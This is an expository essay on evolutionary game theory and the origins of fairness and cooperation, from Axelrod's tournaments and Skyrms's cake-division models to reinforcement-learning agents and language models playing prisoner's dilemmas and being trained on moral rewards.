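Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received 14 entries from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and added a program that chose its moves at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, each match lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable.

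The simplest entry, tit for tat, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. The Axelrod library's *overview of strategies* credits it to Anatol Rapoport. Tit for tat also won the second tournament, described in Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), even though the 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design programs to exploit them. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) connected the surviving original code for the second tournament's strategies to modern software, so the old programs can play again without anyone reinterpreting them.

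Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects until the other player has. It wins tournaments by cooperating profitably with many opponents while more aggressive programs do badly against each other. Its success therefore depends on which other programs enter. Suppose the only entrants are tit for tat, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each plays 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. A second tournament adds permanent retaliation.

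| | Total with three entrants | Total with four entrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 999 | 1,399 |
| **Always cooperate** | 800 | 1,200 |
| **Always defect** | 1,002 | 1,204 |
| **Permanent retaliation** | – | 1,399 |

The defector wins the first tournament by three points because it scores 600 points against the program that always cooperates. Adding one more entrant that retaliates puts it far behind. Researchers who reanalysed the data from Axelrod's first tournament also concluded that tit for tat owed its success partly to the tournament's design.

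Mistakes are another problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns exploiting each other. Each then averages a payoff of 1.5 a round instead of 2 until another accident ends the cycle.

A tournament also has a fixed list of entrants, whereas in a population the successful strategies become more common. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, considers a population that contains only tit for tat and constant defection, with a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. The table gives the expected total for the strategy on the left. (Skyrms, a philosopher, adds 1 to every payoff, which changes none of the comparisons.)

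| | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Constant defection** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so a population made up entirely of either one will stay that way. Tit for tat spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already use it, and a population that starts half and half ends in universal defection. If the chance of another round is 0.9, the threshold is only a ninth. Longer relationships make cooperation easier to start, but tit for tat still has to reach the threshold somehow. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested that cooperation began among relatives. Another possibility is what Skyrms calls a secret handshake. A few newcomers send a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. Against defectors, they do as well as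 the defectors do against each other, and they do better when they meet other newcomers.

### Programs that inspect one another

A program that plays tit for tat gets information about its opponent from earlier rounds. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson, a former student of Gauthier's, asked what would happen if programs could instead read one another's code before a single encounter. This makes Gauthier's idea of a disposition precise, because a disposition is then code that other players can inspect.

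A conditional cooperator in Danielson's sense cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would otherwise defect, so it takes advantage of anyone who would cooperate regardless. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | Always cooperates | Conditional | Reciprocal | Always defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
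| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Conditional** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins, and Danielson concluded that it improves on Gauthier's constrained maximizer. It's hard to call it morally better, since its whole advantage comes from exploiting unconditional cooperators. But a population of conditional cooperators has a weakness. Its members earn 2 with each other, and so does anyone among them who always cooperates, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common. A defector who then arrives will have many players to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional cooperators first.

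A conditional cooperator that inspects another program has to predict what that program will do. If the other program is also a conditional cooperator, its choice depends on the same prediction about the first, and the two may go on checking each other forever. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but it will then defect against a program with different wording that behaves identically.

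### Dividing a cake

Skyrms made fairness his main subject in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Two people must divide a cake to which neither has a special claim. Without consulting each other, they each demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of it. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. A player who demands 1/3 is modest, one who demands 1/2 is fair, and one who demands 2/3 is greedy.

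| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest gets** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair gets** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy gets** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Two fair players are in equilibrium, but so are a modest player and a greedy one, and rationality alone can't tell people which equilibrium to expect. Skyrms asked whether evolution would favour one of them. He used the replicator dynamics, an equation by which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average:

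dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, Uᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and Ū is the average payoff across the whole population. If generations are separate, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by Uᵢ/Ū. Biologists devised the equation to model reproduction, but it also describes some kinds of imitation.

Suppose a third of a large population plays each strategy, and people meet at random. Modest players always get 1/3. Fair players get 1/2 unless they meet a greedy one, which happens a third of the time, so they average 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 only when they meet a modest one, so they average 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The population average is 8/27, a little under 0.3. Greedy players earn less than this average, so their share of the population falls to a quarter in the next generation.

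| Generation | Modest | Fair | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 36.4% | 49.7% | 13.9% |

With fewer greedy players about, fair players fail less often and pull ahead of the modest. Eventually everyone demands half.

A population can also get stuck in a wasteful state with no fair players. Suppose half are modest and half are greedy. The modest get 1/3, and the greedy get 2/3 half the time, which also averages 1/3. If the greedy become slightly more common, they meet each other more often and their earnings fall, so the balance returns. A fair newcomer would get 1/2 from the modest and nothing from the greedy, an average of only 1/4, and would die out. This state wastes a third of the cake on average. A quarter of meetings are between two greedy players, who waste all of it, and another quarter are between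 two modest players, who leave a third uneaten.

Where a population ends up therefore depends on where it starts. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated the basins for a version in which two people divide ten dimes. They ran 100,000 populations from random starting points and counted how many reached each equilibrium.

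| Final demands | Populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |

Fair division evolved from 57 to 63 per cent of starting points, depending on how finely the money was divided. Most of the unfair outcomes were mild. In the most common one, two thirds of the population demand 4 dimes and one third demand 6, which wastes a fifth of the money on average. But the computer drew the starting points at random, so these percentages are probabilities for human history only if early human populations were equally likely to start anywhere, which we don't know.

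Random experiments can free a population from a wasteful equilibrium. The economist Peyton Young proved that if people try random demands, but rarely enough, the population will spend almost all of its time at fair division in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms point out that getting there may take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 stuck at demands of 4 and 6, fair players do better than the rest only if they make up more than 2/15 of the population, so 1,334 people who usually demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

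### When like meets like

So far players have met at random. Skyrms next let players meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, a player who uses it meets another such player with probability x + e(1 − x), where e measures the correlation. At e = 0 meetings are random, and at e = 1 players meet only others with the same strategy.

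When e = 1/5, greedy players meet each other more often, so at equilibrium with modest players they make up 3/8 of the population instead of half. A fair newcomer meets another fair player a fifth of the time and a modest player half the time, and so earns 1/2 × 7/10 = 0.35. That is more than the 1/3 everyone else gets, so fair players multiply. Skyrms proves in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that with this much correlation, every population that contains any fair players ends with everyone demanding half. By the same payoff calculation, fair newcomers can invade whenever e is more than 1/6.

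Correlation can also sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. With random meetings, cooperators and defectors face the same mixture of partners, so defectors always earn more and take over. With correlation e and a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns 2e + 2(1 − e)x and a defector earns 1 + 2(1 − e)x, so cooperators do better when e is more than 1/2. The same threshold applies to patience in the repeated game and to the moral weight κ of homo moralis. Skyrms argues that every evolutionary explanation of cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma relies on some kind of correlation. Tit for tat produces this correlation by learning to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

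Correlation can also favour bad behaviour. Suppose cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 2 and 0 respectively. Everyone does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if players always meet the opposite type, cooperators get 1 and defectors get 2, so a strategy that harms its own user spreads because it harms others more. Skyrms gives the example of *E. coli* strains that make a poison that kills other strains, but reproduce less as a result. A few poison-making bacteria can't take over a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can spread across a dish.

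### Who would choose to meet whom?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, thought Skyrms had said too little about why people who divide cakes should tend to meet others with the same strategy. Relatives might share a strategy and often meet, but there is no evidence that people inherit strategies for this game. Skyrms also wanted his explanation to cover learning and culture. If people learn and choose their partners, fair players have a reason to look for each other, but greedy players have a reason to avoid each other and modest players don't care whom they meet.

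D'Arms and his co-authors wrote their own simulation, in which a finite population pairs off in each round. Its results were similar to those of Skyrms's model, both when pairing was random and when every type favoured its own kind by 0.2. They then changed which types chose their partners.

1. Only fair players sought out their own kind, still by 0.2. The mixture of modest and greedy players became stable again.
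2. Greedy players also avoided their own kind by the same amount. The basin leading to that mixture grew by about 67 per cent.
3. Fair and greedy players both paid a cost for being choosy. The basin grew by about another 13 per cent, since modest players can accept anyone and so pay nothing.

The first change matters because Skyrms's correlation helped fair players partly by forcing greedy ones to meet each other. Without that, half the population stays greedy, and a fair newcomer earns 1/2 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2) = 0.3, which is too little to survive.

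Skyrms replied with proofs that fair division remains stable under a wide range of learning rules, and that small changes to his model with correlation don't alter the result. He agreed that larger changes to who meets whom can alter it, and that a full explanation would need independent evidence for the correlation. He also suspected that the unfair mixture would become unstable again if people could pick their partners more accurately. D'Arms and his co-authors seem to be right on the main point, because fairness depends on whether greedy people meet each other more often or less often than chance, and a proof about small changes can't establish that.

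D'Arms and his co-authors proposed that an evolutionary explanation of fairness should be representative, meaning that it uses a game our ancestors often played. It should also be robust, giving the same result from many starting points and under varied assumptions, and flexible, working through more than one psychological or cultural mechanism. Cake division may not be representative, because few people have ever submitted simultaneous bids to a referee who keeps the cake if they ask for too much. Perhaps the bids stand for an argument during which the food spoils, but people who hunt and then argue over the meat usually know each other, which makes the assumption of random meetings implausible. Applying the game to social carnivores raises a similar problem, and D'Arms and his co-authors say, based on nature documentaries they have seen, that lions don't share equally.

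D'Arms and his co-authors had the same worry about Axelrod's best-known application. During the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill unless the other side had done so first, and Axelrod interpreted this as tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma. But they doubt that the soldiers had anything to gain by shooting first, and it wasn't a prisoner's dilemma if they had nothing to gain.

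In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) add that Skyrms left out some possible strategies. A player might toss a coin to decide whether to demand 1/3 or 2/3. In a population of coin-tossers everyone averages 1/3, while a fair newcomer, who demands 1/2, averages 1/4, so this population is stable as well.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms found that correlation can arise without anyone choosing it. They placed 10,000 players on a 100-by-100 grid and had each one divide ten dimes with each of the eight players around her. Each player then copied her most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than she did. To find out whether the grid or the copying made the difference, they also ran versions with a less strict copying rule, and versions in which every player got eight random "neighbours" in each generation. The table shows how many runs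 out of 10,000 ended with everyone demanding half.

| | Fixed neighbours | New random neighbours each time |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy the most successful** | 9,972 | 6,833 |
| **Copy any better neighbour, favouring the most successful** | 9,973 | 6,964 |

Placing players on a grid made fair division both more likely and faster to evolve. It took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 in a population that meets at random. In a large set of runs, the only grid populations that didn't reach fair division had started with fewer than 17 fair players among the 10,000.

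Fairness spreads outward from the edge of a block of fair players, who demand 5. If the block borders a region of players who demand 4 or 6, a fair player one row inside it has eight fair neighbours and earns 40. A player just across the border who demands 6 gets nothing from her three fair neighbours. Even if her other five neighbours all demand 4, she earns only 30, less than the 35 earned by the fair players next to her. Nobody in the block copies her, and players outside it begin to copy the fair players. A player in the same position who demands 9 can do better for a while. If her other five neighbours each demand 1, she earns 45 and all her neighbours copy her. But those who copied her on the fair side of the border now meet only fair players and others who demand 9, so they earn nothing and go back to demanding 5 in the next generation.

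This answers part of the objection about correlation, because players end up near others like themselves just by copying their neighbours. Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, developed another spatial model in reply to D'Arms and his co-authors, and reports that it reaches fair division more reliably than their model or Skyrms's. But players on a grid can't move away, even when a greedy player surrounded by greedy neighbours would do better among modest strangers. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that early human bargaining was more like bargaining with neighbours than with strangers. That is plausible for a small band whose members can't easily leave.

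### Populations divided into groups

The players in these models all look alike to one another. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) reviews what happens when players belong to visible groups, such as sexes, castes or races, and can treat members of another group differently from their own.

Suppose a population is divided into greens and yellows, who differ only in colour and learn from members of their own group. Dealings within each group evolve as before, usually towards equal shares. Between the groups, three conventions are stable: both demand half, greens demand 2/3 and yellows 1/3, or the reverse. When greens demand 2/3, a yellow who demands half from a green gets nothing instead of 1/3, so no yellow can do better by acting alone.

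Chance differences in how the groups start out are enough to produce such a convention. Suppose that in dealings between the groups, 60 per cent of yellows start out modest and 60 per cent of greens start out greedy, with the rest of each group divided equally between the other two demands. Yellows get 1/3 on average by being modest, 0.2 by being fair and about 0.13 by being greedy, so they learn to be modest. As more yellows become modest, greens get more by being greedy.

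Groups also remove an advantage that fairness has in a single population, where a mixture of modest and greedy players wastes food because greedy players keep meeting each other. When players can tell from colour who will be greedy, a demand for 2/3 always meets a demand for 1/3, so no food is wasted and the discriminatory convention is as efficient as the fair one.

Real groups rarely start out equal, and O'Connor describes several differences that make unfairness more likely. If one group has more to fall back on when bargaining fails, it risks less by making aggressive demands and tends to end up with the larger share. That may let it save more and bargain harder next time. Group size can matter too. If a tenth of a population is yellow, the rest are green, and people meet at random, each yellow meets greens nine times as often as each green meets yellows. Yellows therefore learn to deal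 with greens faster than greens learn to deal with yellows. Yellows often learn to make safe, low demands, and greens then learn to take advantage. Learning faster can sometimes help a minority instead, if high demands bring better results at the start.

Unfair conventions disappear from the models if people can change groups freely, because those who get less join the group that gets more. Such conventions are also less likely when group membership is hard to recognise. O'Connor infers that moral education or training against bias may achieve little on its own, since a person who gives up a low demand while everyone else carries on ends up worse off. Redistribution, or places where disadvantaged people can meet and coordinate their demands, might do more.

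O'Connor concludes that we should usually expect unfairness where social categories exist. The models better support a slightly weaker conclusion. In an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, two equal groups reached the fair convention most often, but they also regularly reached the unfair ones. The stronger claim depends on how common inequalities of power and numbers are in real societies, which is a question for historians and sociologists. O'Connor also accepts that models of free bargaining leave out the conquest and enslavement by which many unequal arrangements began. Still, discrimination can arise in these models without prejudice or coercion. If a distribution is just whenever it results from voluntary exchanges, as the philosopher Robert Nozick held, then the unequal convention between greens and yellows would seem to be just too.

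### Has the model explained morality?

Even if all the difficulties about correlation and groups were solved, and we knew that human populations were bound to settle on equal shares, nobody in the model would feel obliged to share, resent a greedy partner or feel guilty about being greedy. They would demand half because demanding more would lower their returns. D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, argues that we have to say what we mean by morality before we can claim to explain it. On one plausible view, morality depends on sanctions, and Skyrms's model doesn't meet the constraints this view places on an explanation. In a passage quoted by Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, D'Arms says that people in such a model need no tendency to feel guilty when they demand too much, because "recognition of the lost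 returns should suffice".

This makes the model worse than incomplete, because if losing out were enough to keep people fair, guilt would serve no purpose and its existence would be unexplained. Barrett and his co-authors add that a demand for half is a poor proxy for a sense of justice, since many people think a bigger share should go to whoever needs the cake more or did more to bake it. They also suggest that people in experiments may demand half because they assume the other player will think as they do, in which case the behaviour would have no particular connection to ethics.

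In his book, Skyrms calls the result "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice, and he later wrote that he had chosen the words carefully and meant the claim to be modest. Showing that an equilibrium is stable explains only how a practice could have lasted. A model comes close to explaining why the practice had to arise only if it reaches that equilibrium from every starting point, and the cake-division model does so only with enough correlation. The modesty of Skyrms's claim is a good answer to critics who thought he had claimed too much about equal shares. It helps less against D'Arms, because explaining why people divide things equally may not even begin to explain why they think they ought to.

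Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, thinks the models would be more robust if theorists had a clearer idea of what they represent. Theorists have used the prisoner's dilemma, cake division and several other games to represent fairness, altruism, cooperation and justice, often without saying which of these they mean. The choice of game matters because, when players meet at random, cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma, while equal shares usually win in cake division. Ernst therefore proposes defining a class of "fairness games", in which rational players might reach an unfair outcome even though a different outcome is both fair and efficient. If a mechanism such as correlation made fair outcomes more likely throughout the class, the explanation would not depend on which game the modeller picked.

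This is a sensible test, but the definition needs more work, as Ernst accepts. He says equal division is the only efficient outcome in a bargaining game, but a split of 2/3 and 1/3 is also efficient, since neither player could get more without the other getting less. The definition can't identify the fair outcome unless someone adds a principle of equality, in which case the theorist has supplied the moral idea.

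Alexander came to doubt the whole approach. In a 2007 book he argued that these models can show why people would come to act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, but not why people really punish. A modeller can name a strategy "punish", but the computer would produce the same results if the strategy were named "reduce the other player's score". The models would apply equally well to people who read out a list of profitable rules every morning and followed them without any moral feeling.

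Volkov replies that it depends on what one takes morality to be. He adopts the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and follows psychologists who define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do. Anger, for example, is a response to being wronged that inclines people to punish. A program can represent that inclination separately from the act, so researchers can use a model to test whether the inclination spreads even among people who don't always act on it.

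In Volkov's demonstration, 200 players on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some have no emotions. The others suffer an extra loss when a neighbour defects against them, and may then punish the neighbour at some loss to themselves and get satisfaction from it. They are also reluctant to switch to defection unless it raises their payoff by more than a set amount. Players switch between cooperation and defection fairly often, but switch more slowly between having and lacking emotions. With one group of settings, emotional and unemotional cooperators coexisted. With another, only emotional players survived, and some of them were defectors. Volkov considers the second population more moral because all its members have the emotion, even though some behave badly.

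That is an odd thing to say about a population with more cheating in it, but the older models didn't distinguish people who do wrong and feel bad about it from people who do wrong and feel nothing. The simulation is very weak evidence about how anger evolved, and Volkov himself calls it "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger. His description also suggests that players' feelings count towards the payoffs that decide which type spreads. In the first set of runs, the satisfaction of punishing is worth 2, the act of punishing takes away 0.5 and the hurt of being wronged takes away 1. An angry player who is cheated and punishes the cheat therefore ends up 0.5 better off than an unemotional player who is cheated. If satisfaction counts directly towards success, it isn't surprising that anger survives. In a better test, anger would lower a player's payoff and could raise it only by changing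 how others treated that player.

Volkov concedes that no such model can explain what guilt or anger feels like. He thinks the real puzzle is why people have emotions that so often make them act against their own interests, and a simulation can address that. The simulation would still need to distinguish moral anger from ordinary frustration. Someone who loses a cake to a greedy partner and someone who loses it to a dog may both be furious and want to hit back, but only the first thinks that the other had no right to the cake.

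## Artificial agents that learn to play social dilemmas

The simulated players described so far either kept to one strategy or copied a more successful neighbour. Computer scientists also build players that start with no strategy and develop one by trial and error, using the rewards they receive. This method, called reinforcement learning, combines game theory and learning, because the player is in a game and the examples it learns from are the results of its own moves.

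### How a selfish learner comes to defect

Suppose two learning agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma thousands of times. Each remembers only what the two of them did in the last round. That makes four possible situations, and in each the agent can cooperate or defect. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each of these eight options. After every round it corrects the estimate for the option it has just tried:

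new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate).

The 0.01 limits how far one round can move an estimate, and the 0.9 is the weight on the future, which earlier sections called δ. If every estimate starts at 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and raises its estimate for defecting to 0.03. If it had cooperated instead, it would have raised its estimate for cooperating to 0.02.

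At first the agents choose at random, and they gradually shift towards whichever option has the higher estimate. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating earns 1 on average and defecting earns 2, and neither affects the partner's next move. So both agents learn to prefer defecting. By the time their moves are no longer random, each faces a defector, against which cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1.

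Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran agents of this kind for 10,000 rounds, using the two numbers in the formula above, and repeated each pairing 100 times. Their selfish agents learned to defect against everyone, even though cooperation was also an equilibrium. The agents put a weight of 0.9 on the future, far above the 1/2 at which permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile. But an agent can learn from the threat of retaliation only if its partner is already carrying it out while the agent is still experimenting, and at that stage both agents were moving at random.

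### Rewards for being moral

An agent can learn from a moral reward instead of its own payoff. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, places this method between two extremes. At one extreme, programmers write moral rules into a machine, but the rules may conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot stands still while its colleagues are in danger because moving either way might break a law. At the other extreme, a machine infers values from human behaviour without anyone stating a principle, which makes it hard to know what it has inferred. With a moral reward, a person states the principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

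The table gives the reward that four kinds of agent get from one round with the standard payoffs. The equality reward is 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum. (Tennant and colleagues add 1 to every payoff. This changes no comparison in the table, though unequal outcomes then earn the equality agent 0.4 instead of 0.)

| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
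|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Utilitarian** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A rule-following agent received a reward of −5 whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Another agent's reward was half equality and half kindness.

For the utilitarian agent, cooperating is best against any partner. It earns 4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the partner defects. The agent is in effect the altruist discussed earlier, with full weight on the other player's payoff, so it no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is therefore easy to learn, and the agent will keep cooperating whatever its partner does.

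When the utilitarian, rule-following, kind and mixed agents met one another, they always ended up cooperating. A selfish partner exploited all four of them in every run. With the standard payoffs, that gives the moral agent 0 a round and the selfish one 3. The utilitarian agent has no cause for complaint by its own reward, since a total of 3 is better than the 2 that a pair of defectors would share. A cleverer utilitarian might retaliate for a while to teach the partner that cooperation pays, because the total could then rise to 4, but these agents never discovered that. (In larger mixed populations, according to *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), certain moral learners do steer selfish ones towards cooperation.)

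The rule-following agent lost even though its rule permits retaliation. After a partner defects, it earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects. With these rewards, the formula keeps both estimates at exactly 0, so learning gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. It cooperated with defectors presumably because of how the program breaks ties. If the program had broken ties the other way, the agent would have played tit for tat, which a constant defector can exploit only once. So the experiment doesn't show that anyone who keeps this rule is easy to exploit.

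The equality reward has a different flaw. It gives the agent no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the players are equal in both. Equality agents protected themselves by defecting against selfish partners, but half of their meetings with each other also ended in mutual defection. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, although with longer training they slowly came to cooperate. When kindness was added to the reward, the agent behaved just like the kind one, so it stopped exploiting others but lost its protection against selfish partners.

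Selfish agents exploited moral ones less often in other games. Tennant separates two motives for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, greed (defecting against a cooperator earns 3 rather than 2) and fear (defecting against a defector earns 1 rather than 0). In a game with greed but no fear, selfish agents exploited the four cooperative kinds in 56 or 57 per cent of runs, compared with all runs of the prisoner's dilemma. Even two selfish agents cooperated in 21 per cent of runs of this game. In a game with fear but no greed, selfish agents exploited the cooperative kinds in at most 43 per cent of runs.

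### MoralityGym

In these games an agent cooperates or defects in a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real dilemmas extend over time. Overfishing a lake, for example, takes many separate actions. An agent that has to work out many small steps may also do harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

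*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds in which this can happen, most of them variations on the trolley problem. A robot has to walk to a goal. It loses 1 point for every step, gains 100 for arriving and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. On the way it can pull levers or push people, and the program records who comes to harm and whether the robot caused it by a push. Conitzer and colleagues' game tree for the runaway train could not represent this kind of information.

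The moral score is separate from the reward. A designer ranks several norms and gives each a weight large enough that a difference of 0.01 in its score outweighs everything ranked below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. In one world, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. If the harm score starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each death, the totals are as follows.

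| | "Don't push" ranked above "minimise deaths" | "Minimise deaths" ranked above "don't push" |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** (5 die) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Pull the lever** (3 die) | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push** (1 dies) | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, pulling the lever saves two lives but adds only 0.002 to the score, so the score can be close to 1 despite many avoidable deaths. Rosen and colleagues also report a separate score for each norm, which is more informative.

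In the classic switch case, with human deaths as the top concern, an agent that learned from the task reward alone scored 0.037. A robot making random moves scored 0.297, presumably because it sometimes reached the lever by chance. Subtracting a moral penalty from the reward during training raised the score to 0.935, and agents trained this way did best in every scenario. But the test applied the same norms they had trained on, so the result shows that they can learn to obey a ranking someone has given them. Some of the scenarios are also fairly easy. In one that allows the robot to sacrifice itself, random moves scored 0.955, while a method designed for learning under constraints scored 0.849.

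### Language models as players

A language model can play these games without special training. The experimenter describes the payoffs and the previous round in a prompt, and the model replies with a move.

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports rates from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Nano is a small model, so the gap between the two could reflect size as well as maker. But Anthropic's four leading models all fell between 69 and 71.5 per cent, so how a company trains its models probably affects the rate. Models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained, so the rate does not measure general generosity.

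In repeated games, a high rate of cooperation may not show any moral preference. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of moves through round 15 of a game that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Nobody had told the models that round 15 was the last, and with these payoffs selfish players could also have cooperated if they put the chance of another round at 1/2 or more. If the players had known which round was the last, backward induction would have led selfish players to defect throughout, and the cooperation would have needed some other explanation.

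A more revealing test is to change something that should matter to a strategic player, such as whether the opponent stays the same, since it is much harder to reward and punish opponents who keep changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same opponent, whereas the five models in the study (Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi) cooperated somewhat less on the whole. Three of the models cooperated nearly all the time in both conditions. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) likewise found that repetition did not systematically raise cooperation among four models in four games. This is weaker evidence because the study looked at the final round, when even a patient player has the least reason to cooperate. Still, some of these models seem to cooperate out of habit rather than as a strategy for dealing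 with a particular partner.

An agent's behaviour can depend on the subject of a dilemma as well as its payoffs. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) presented the same kinds of game either neutrally or as decisions about privacy, green production or reporting under a contract, and in some versions put the agent's survival at risk. How morally the models behaved varied with both the framing and the risk to survival. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. This may be because a public goods game allows small contributions, whereas the prisoner's dilemma allows only full cooperation or none.

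### Training a language model on moral rewards

Researchers can also train a model to play in a particular way. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports training OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce the choices calculated for a selfish player and for a homo moralis in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. This method requires someone to work out the right answer to every training case, a step that a moral reward makes unnecessary.

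Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, gave such rewards to Gemma2-2b, a small Google model from 2024. The model played against tit for tat. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. One version learned from its own points and another from the two players' total. A rule-trained version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma appears in so many books and web pages that a model might recall how one is supposed to play it, so the prompt left out the name of the game and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and called the moves action1 and action2.

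The version trained on its own points learned to defect. That was a mistake even for a selfish player, because tit for tat answers constant defection with defection, which earns 1 point a round, while constant cooperation would have earned 3. The training apparently counted only the payoff of the current round, as if δ were 0. The versions trained on the total and on the rule learned to cooperate, even though every version was prompted for the move that would achieve the highest score. Models that had first learned to defect could unlearn it through a period of moral training, after which they played much like models that had never had selfish training.

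Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with new names for the moves (action3 and action4) and a partner who moved at random. The rule-trained model followed its rule almost perfectly in all five. The model trained on the total payoff cooperated nearly every time, including in a game where defecting would have increased the total. In the training game, cooperating maximises the total, and the model had evidently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

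The rule-trained model may also have learned something simpler than its rule. It mostly defected after its partner defected and rarely after its partner cooperated, so copying its partner's last move would explain nearly all of its choices. Its training partner had used that same strategy.

The models also relied on the names of the actions as a shortcut. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the models behaved differently because they had learned a fixed meaning for each word in training. They also tended to make their usual choices when a prompt used the same words but contained no payoffs. The test with new names shows that these learned meanings can't fully explain the models' behaviour, but the test was imperfect because action3, like action1, was the lower-numbered move and stood for cooperation.

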